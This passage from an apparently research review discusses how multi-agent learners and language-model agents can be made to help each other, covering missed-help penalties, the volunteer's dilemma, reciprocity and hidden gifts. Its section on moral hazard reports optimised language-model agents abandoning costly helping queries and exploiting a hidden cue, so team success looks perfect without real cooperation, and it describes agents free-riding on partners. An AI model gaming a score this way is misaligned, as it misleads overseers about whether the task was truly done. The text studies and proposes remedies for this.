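Their method also computes how sensitive each agent's future state is to every other agent's actions, which a responsibility rule could use more directly. In a flock of 125, the average sensitivity was about 700 times as high between pairs in the nearest distance band as between pairs in the next. This sensitivity is a graded version of the test for who can help whom, but the program derives it from known equations of motion, and the agents do not learn it.

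### Could empowerment replace the foraging rules?

Collins wrote in 2025 that he was investigating empowerment as a basis for implicit responsibility, but he gave no formula or results. One natural reading is that a neighbour is in need when its own empowerment will stay low without help, and that a forager can help when it has transfer empowerment over that neighbour.

Some of this would work in the foraging world, where a helpless forager has no empowerment and a berry restores it. But a forager with 2 units of energy, an empty store and both berries at least three steps away can still have a two-step empowerment of 3.46 bits, because it can reach 11 cells in two steps from a central cell of the four-by-four grid. It will be helpless in every one of those cells. Without help, its empowerment falls to zero only at a look-ahead of eight steps, when it would be dead wherever it went. With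 six actions per step, there are about 1.7 million action sequences of that length.

Empowerment also does not reflect urgency. It is zero for a helpless forager whether it has six steps to live or one. Adjusting for health, as the dungeon companion did, would help with foragers that can still move, but a designer would have to decide that health matters and by how much, which brings back some of the hand-written knowledge that empowerment was supposed to replace.

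Transfer empowerment is also a flawed test of ability because it includes influence that doesn't help the other agent. A forager with no berries to give may still be able to change its neighbour's future by taking the berry the neighbour is heading for.

### Adding the other agent's welfare

Jaques and colleagues suggest that agents could develop a form of "empathy" by simulating how their actions affect another agent's value function, its estimate of its own future reward. This would combine ability and welfare in one estimate. Let Ŵ(a) be A's estimate of how well B will fare if A takes action a. The help that A has missed is then

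M(a) = max Ŵ(a′) − Ŵ(a)

where the maximum is over the actions A could afford to take. The responsibility penalty could be a fixed fraction of M. In the table, A has two options in each situation and they fully determine what happens to B.

| Situation | A's influence on B's state | B's welfare under each option | Missed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is starving, and A can throw a berry or walk on | 1 bit | 3 or 0 | 3 if A walks on |
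| B is fed, and A can leave B's next berry or take it | 1 bit | 3 or 2 | 1 if A takes it |
| B is fed, and A can make it pass on the left or the right | 1 bit | 3 or 3 | 0 |
| B is starving, and A has nothing to give | 0 bits | 0 or 0 | 0 |

Influence alone cannot distinguish the first three situations. B's welfare alone is also insufficient, because B ends up with 0 whether the forager walked past a starving neighbour or had nothing to give. Missed help distinguishes these cases and also accounts for harm.

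Both parts of the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the penalty is half the missed help, a berry is worth 3 to a starving B, and throwing one lowers A's reward by 1. If A correctly expects a throw to reach B, the penalty for walking past is 1.5, so A throws. If A wrongly thinks the throw has only a 50% chance of reaching B, the penalty falls to 0.75 and A walks on. If B is behind a wall and a throw has a 10% chance of reaching it, but A believes the chance is 90%, the penalty is 1.35, so A gives up a berry for an expected benefit to B of 0.3.

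Errors about welfare can be worse, because they do more damage when the agent has better control. The helper that blocked the corridor would have done less harm if it had been bad at predicting where the leader could go.

Random errors bias the result upward, because the formula picks the highest of several estimates. Suppose none of A's six actions makes any difference to B, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the six will be about 1.27 above the truth on average, so A will seem to have missed that much help per step. A would be penalized for neglect that never happened, and might learn to avoid B. Choosing the best action with one set of estimates and scoring it with a second, independent set would remove the bias in this example.

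Underestimating the value of help is harder to correct. A forager that wrongly predicts its berries won't reach anyone doesn't throw them, so it collects no evidence that they would. In the foraging experiment, random throws were probably too rare to correct this error. The hand-written rules avoided the problem because they gave the program the value of help from the start. An agent that has to learn that value would need to practise helping before it could judge how much harm its neglect had done.

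## Several possible helpers, free riders and help that goes unseen

An agent learns less from practice when others could help too, because the value of its own help then depends on what they do. Suppose robot C is stuck behind its door again, and any one of three robots outside can open it by pressing a button. The three choose at the same time whether to press. Pressing lowers a robot's reward by 1, and if nobody presses, each of the three loses 2.

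A robot that expects the others to do nothing will press, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. If all three expect this, all three press, and two of the presses achieve nothing.

One press is enough, and in every equilibrium without random choices exactly one robot presses, but nothing determines which one. If the robots all follow the same policy, as agents trained alike may well do, then in equilibrium each presses with probability 0.29. For any one robot, the other two both fail to press half the time, so it loses 1 on average whether it presses or not. The same penalty therefore produces too little help 35% of the time, when nobody presses, and too much 21% of the time, when two or three do. Exactly one robot presses the remaining 44% of the time.

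Dividing the 2 equally, as the Shapley value would, leaves each robot with a penalty of 2/3. That is less than the 1 it would lose by pressing, so no robot presses, whatever it expects the others to do, and the group loses 2 instead of 1.

| Possible helpers | Penalty of 2 on each: chance that a given robot presses | Penalty of 2 on each: chance that nobody presses | Each robot's share if they divide the 2 |
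|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 13% | 44% | 0.33 |

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. *Coopshift* (2026) uses a three-player version to test cooperation among language models, and *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies it to people who pass an injured person on their way out of a building. In that model, too, each passer-by is less likely to help when there are more passers-by.

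A larger penalty makes failure rarer but wastes more effort. With three robots, the designer would need a penalty of about 21.5 on each to reduce the chance of nobody pressing to 1%, and an average of 2.4 robots would then press. The code of Collins and colleagues would create this game in any group of three or more foragers, because it deducts the full penalty from every forager that could have helped. Foragers have several steps to see whether somebody else throws a berry, but they can all wait until the last step and then face the same choice.

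A simple remedy is to make one agent responsible, such as the nearest. If only that robot faces a penalty of 2, only it presses its button. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents, likewise concludes that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can keep responsibility from becoming too diffuse. But C stays trapped if the chosen robot's button is broken, unless the duty passes to the next robot in time.

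### Diffusion of responsibility in learners

Psychologists have used the term "diffusion of responsibility" since the 1960s for people's tendency to help less when other bystanders are present. In *Solving the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) found something similar in agents that all received the same team reward and so had no selfish motive.

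One of Fu and colleagues' tests works like a fragile bridge. Each of N agents picks one of ten actions, one of which is crossing. The team's reward is the number of agents that cross divided by N − 1, but if all N cross, the bridge collapses and the reward is zero. The best possible reward is therefore 1, earned when exactly one agent stays behind. They trained groups of agents with two algorithms. PPO-MA adjusts the agents' action probabilities directly, while QMIX learns action values and divides the credit for the team's reward among the agents. The table shows the average reward in this test.

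| Agents | PPO-MA | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The cause is exploration. Early in training the agents act almost at random, so 15 agents would all cross together about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. In their experience, more crossing brings more reward, so every agent becomes more likely to cross. An agent gains by staying behind only when the chance that all the others cross exceeds 1/N. With 15 agents, each of the others must cross about 82% of the time, and with 50 agents about 92%. The algorithm also rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their choices, which stops them from becoming that predictable, so during training at least one agent nearly always stays behind by accident. If every agent later takes its most probable action,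 they all cross and the bridge collapses.

A responsibility penalty could fail in the same way. Suppose 15 robots stand outside C's door. A robot loses 1 by pressing, and each robot loses 2 if nobody presses. While exploring, each robot presses at random one time in twenty. The chance that none of the other 14 presses is 0.49, so a robot that doesn't press loses 0.98 on average, slightly less than it would lose by pressing. Every robot therefore learns not to press, and when training ends and the random presses stop, nobody opens the door.

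Fu and colleagues' remedy, policy resonance, coordinates when agents explore. In the second stage of training, the program regularly has all the agents stop exploring at once and take their most probable actions. They explore more the rest of the time, which keeps each agent's overall action probabilities roughly the same. The bridge then collapses often enough for the team to learn from it, and PPO-MA learned the best policy even with 30 or more agents. In a simulated battle between 50 trained agents and 60 scripted enemies, the method raised another algorithm's win rate from 50% to above 80%, and a faster variant raised it to above 95%. Policy resonance needs a central program to synchronise the agents during training, which independent owners might not agree to.

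Language-model agents can also show the human pattern, depending on how they are designed. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 26 simulated people, all running on Llama-3-70B, witness an epileptic seizure in groups of two, three or six. Agents with ordinary planning and memory took responsibility nearly 100% of the time in groups of every size. Agents that also imagined how events might unfold did so 100% of the time in groups of two, 62% in groups of three and 38% in groups of six. In the larger groups, they tended to wait and see what others did.

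Dong and colleagues wanted to imitate people, so for them the decline was a success. A designer who wants agents to help would prefer the ordinary agents. Agents that reflected on their own character showed no significant decline, and those that saw themselves as responsible acted whatever the size of the group. This is some evidence that an agent's self-imposed duty can persist in larger groups, although it comes from a small simulation with one model.

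### Helping a free rider

An agent that always helps is easy to exploit. In the food-sharing dilemma from the background section, a forager with a large enough penalty shares no matter what its partner does. A selfish partner then gets 3 each round, while the helper loses 1.

Suppose two owners each choose whether to install the penalty in their own forager, and each cares only about the food that forager gets. Their choices have the same payoffs as the foragers' choices to share or keep. Each owner's payoff is 1 higher if it leaves the penalty out, whatever the other owner does, so the dilemma has moved from the foragers to their owners. Willis and colleagues object to intrinsic rewards on these grounds. They add that such rewards often rely on an innate disposition of the agents, with no account of where the additional reward comes from.

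They propose a contract instead, in which agents commit in advance to give each other a fixed proportion of their future rewards. If each forager promises the other a proportion t, sharing food changes its own final payoff by −(1 − t) + 3t, which is positive when t is above one quarter. A selfish forager would then share food, and it would sign the contract because both foragers would end up with 2 instead of 0. The promise has to be binding, because otherwise each forager would do better by keeping all its rewards, much as Lupu and Precup's agents eventually almost stopped giving gifts.

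### Help that depends on what is owed

When contracts are impossible, an agent can protect itself by making its help conditional. Zhou, Hong and Kao built this into an intrinsic reward in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024). Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of what another agent has done for them and what they have done in return.

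The balance uses a measure called value influence. The value influence of i on j is j's expected return after i's actual action, minus the return j could have expected if i had acted as it usually does. A Reciprocator r updates its balance with agent i at each step:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + [influence of i on r] − [influence of r on i]

Its intrinsic reward is

B(t − 1) × [influence of r on i]

Suppose a neighbour does something that raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 3. The balance is now 3, and a favour worth 2 to the neighbour earns the Reciprocator 3 × 2 = 6. The balance then falls to 1. If the neighbour had instead lowered the Reciprocator's expected return by 3, the balance would be −3. The same favour would lose the Reciprocator 6, while harming the neighbour by 2 would earn it 6. The neighbour therefore has a reason to be helpful, even if it cares only about its own reward.

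Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where steady cooperation gives each player −1 per round and steady defection gives −2. Two selfish learners averaged −1.98. When a Reciprocator played a selfish learner, they averaged −1.03 and −1.06. MFOS, a method that learns how to steer its opponents over many training runs, exploited the Reciprocator most, but the gap was small (−1.06 for the Reciprocator and −0.98 for MFOS). In Coins, where each agent can take coins that belong to the other, pairs of Reciprocators learned to collect their own. A Reciprocator also taught a selfish learner to leave more of the Reciprocator's coins alone.

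Like the influence reward in the previous section, this measure assigns no credit to help that is always given. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner began to cooperate reliably, its measured influence fell to zero, and the Reciprocator drifted back into exploiting it. The learner then defected more, the balance moved again, and cooperation returned, in a repeating cycle. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that each agent sees everyone's rewards, and they set the weight on the intrinsic term by hand.

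Reciprocators would make poor rescuers. A helpless forager they have never met has a balance of zero, so feeding it earns them no intrinsic reward. A rescue worth 2 moves the balance to −2. Until the forager returns that benefit, the Reciprocator earns intrinsic reward for harming it.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid the need to see other agents' rewards. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action. It then uses its own value estimates to judge how the partner would fare, as though the two had swapped places:

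cooperative value = own value + α × value in the partner's place

This changes the agent's value estimates, not its reward, so it is not an intrinsic reward in the usual sense, but it has a similar purpose.

In the prisoner's dilemma used by Morri and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In a single round with α = 1, if the partner will cooperate, the agent values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner will defect, it values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2. The agent cooperates in both cases, so a selfish partner can always exploit it. When such an agent was paired with a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, the helper averaged 0.7 per round and the selfish agent 3.7.

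The agent therefore learns a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the partner's value instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a tally of how much worse the partner's actions have been for it than a cooperative partner's would have been. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the tally and cooperates again. The next table gives the two players' combined reward per round.

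| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a switching agent trained beforehand | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other player. Changing only one of the two players produced large improvements.

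Threats worked less well in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where the agents have to coordinate. Two PPO learners had a combined reward of 14. Replacing one of them with an agent that always cooperated gave 18, and using a switching agent instead gave 16. The order is uncertain because each pairing had only five runs and the results varied a good deal between runs. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the always-cooperating agent did, and a zapped partner can't clean the river.

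So far the method works only for two players, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. If three robots left C behind its door, C would have to decide which of them to blame.

Conditional help also fits badly with implicit responsibility, which can apply even when the agent in need cannot return the help. A compromise would be to apply the test of need and ability to the other agent's past. A forager could drop its duty to a neighbour that had food to spare but ignored others in need, and keep its duty to one that never had anything to give. This would protect helpers from free riders, but it would require a reliable record of who could have helped whom.

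### Gifts the receiver cannot see

Such a record is hard to keep when help leaves no trace. If a driver leaves a parking space free for a neighbour, the neighbour may never know. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) calls such favours hidden gifts and presents a simple task built around them.

Two agents move around a grid, each seeing only the nine cells around it. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. Opening its own door earns an agent 0.5, and if both doors open within 150 steps, each agent gets another 1. To earn this bonus, the first agent must open its door and drop the key for the other. It loses nothing by dropping the key, so this is not a social dilemma. But an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent left it there, and the agent that dropped it sees no result until the other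 has found the key, reached its door and opened it.

Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, several of them designed to work out which agent deserves credit for a team's success. With all nine, the trained agents got both doors open less often than agents acting at random. Under most of the specialised team algorithms, agents learned to drop the key less often than random agents do. Some agents still opened their own doors, but others stopped doing even that.

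Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help, but giving each agent a record of its own last action did. With its memory network, an agent could then connect a reward to having dropped the key earlier. Only the plain policy-gradient agents, which use the simplest of these methods, learned to share the key, while the more elaborate algorithms still failed. Malenfant and Richards have not fully explained this, but they suspect that PPO's limits on each update make it hard to adapt to a partner whose behaviour keeps changing.

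The successful agents were still erratic from one stretch of training to the next. Malenfant and Richards reduced this with a correction to the learning update that accounts for how the joint reward depends on a partner that is also learning. The version that worked best needs only the agent's own policy, not the partner's. It had lower variance than LOLA, an established method that predicts the partner's next learning step, but it requires the designer to separate the joint reward from the individual ones.

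A responsibility penalty might suit this task well. A program that sees the whole grid could penalise any agent that has opened its door and keeps the key while the other door is locked. The agent would learn of its neglect directly, without having to trace a missing reward back to a key it never dropped. An agent applying the rule itself would have more trouble, because it sees only nine cells and usually can't tell whether the other door is still locked. Reciprocity would not help much, because a partner that can't see a gift can't add it to its balance and might treat a generous agent as a free rider.

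### Success without help

Hidden help also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether agents are helping. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows how badly a team's results can mislead researchers. Economists use "moral hazard" for what happens when an agent bears the burden of an effort that others can't observe and gets only part of the benefit.

In Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each language-model agent has a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, and one is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by paying for a query. Each agent must choose between making this query for its neighbour and answering its own question for a private reward. An agent that makes the query can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, every agent picks an option, and the team succeeds only if each one picks its most valuable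 safe option.

An episode's score is the average of the agents' scores. A correct private answer adds 0.35, a correct final choice 0.15 and team success 0.50, while a query subtracts 0.10. If both agents in a pair make queries, pass on the warnings and use them, they score 0.55. If both answer their private questions and choose wrongly, they score 0.35. Helping is therefore the better plan unless the agents have another way to find the unsafe option.

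But in the standard version, a pair could skip the queries and still score 1.00, because the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. Nobody told the agents this, but a model could work it out over many episodes. The pair could then answer its private questions and still choose correctly.

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores and rewrites its instructions. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but agents almost stopped helping, with queries falling from 51.1% to 0.3% of opportunities. All three resulting sets of instructions contained the same rule to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and choose the next best.

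To confirm this, Malenfant kept the instructions fixed and changed where the unsafe option was.

| Muse Spark 1.1 | Unsafe option has the highest value | No link with value | Unsafe option has the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team success before optimisation | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Team success after optimisation | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Queries after optimisation | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show that the success rate alone is not very informative. Three optimisation runs produced three sets of instructions, all of which reached 100%. One set had the agents make a query every time, and its success rate stayed at 100% when the unsafe option moved. The other two sets almost never used queries, and their success rates collapsed as Muse's had.

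Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, resembles the measure of missed help in the previous section. For each case, the program creates several versions that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no visible clue can identify the unsafe option in all of them. It replays each version with and without the query. An agent gets credit only if its query improved the score in every version, after subtracting the cost and the private reward it gave up. With this training, Muse and Opus almost always made queries, passed on warnings and acted on them, wherever the unsafe option was. Smaller open models learned to make queries but often didn't act on the warnings.

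The foraging experiment is open to the same doubt, because Collins and colleagues reported only survival. Changing the agents' partners is one way to check whether every member of a team is helping. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found that agents in many standard cooperative tasks learn to free-ride on the partners they train with, then do badly with new ones. A team can therefore score well in training because a few members do all the work. Making agents more wary of what their partners might do reduced free-riding.

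### Whether helping survives a higher price

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing why an agent helps by finding out how much it takes to make it stop. The paper gives the analogy of a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer leaves as soon as the date does, the charity was probably not the reason for coming.

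Mao and colleagues set their test in an orchard with two agents. The tall one can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat all of it, but cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short one can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in picking from shrubs only 30% of the time. An act of help has three steps: the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it. The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by placing a desert between the red fruit and the yellow. The wider the desert, the more time a helper spends crossing it with nothing to eat.

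Three tall agents trained with a dislike of being ahead, weighted at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The deserts were up to 15 cells wide in training and up to 20 in the test. The agent with the largest weight kept helping the most as the desert grew, followed by the one with the middle weight. The agent with the smallest weight stopped helping once it meant giving up more.

Persistence alone is weak evidence, because an agent might cross any desert out of habit. Mao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the agent should respond normally to rising penalties when nobody needs help. They did not test this, and they suspect their agents would fail because they would behave in much the same way without the short agent, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' morality.

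In a similar test for language models, Malenfant used a scripted partner to make the outcome certain and varied exactly how much an agent gained or lost by making a query for its neighbour. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the query when it would lose 0.05 and always did when it would gain 0.05. Claude Fable 5 made the query in 97.9% of the cases where it would lose, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping its neighbour from an unsafe choice. Yet in the full game, without the scripted partner, Fable's query rate fell from 55.6% when there was no penalty for querying to 5.6% when the penalty was 0.15. An agent's willingness to help at a loss in one setting therefore seems to be a poor predictor of its willingness in another.

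For an agent with a responsibility penalty, the test would mostly measure the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 2, the agent helps only when helping reduces its reward by less than 2, and a designer could make it look more devoted by raising the penalty to 20. The most persistent helper isn't the ideal one here either, because implicit responsibility covers only help that requires little sacrifice. A good result would be an agent that helps reliably while the sacrifice is small, stops when it becomes large, and doesn't cross the desert when nobody is on the other side.
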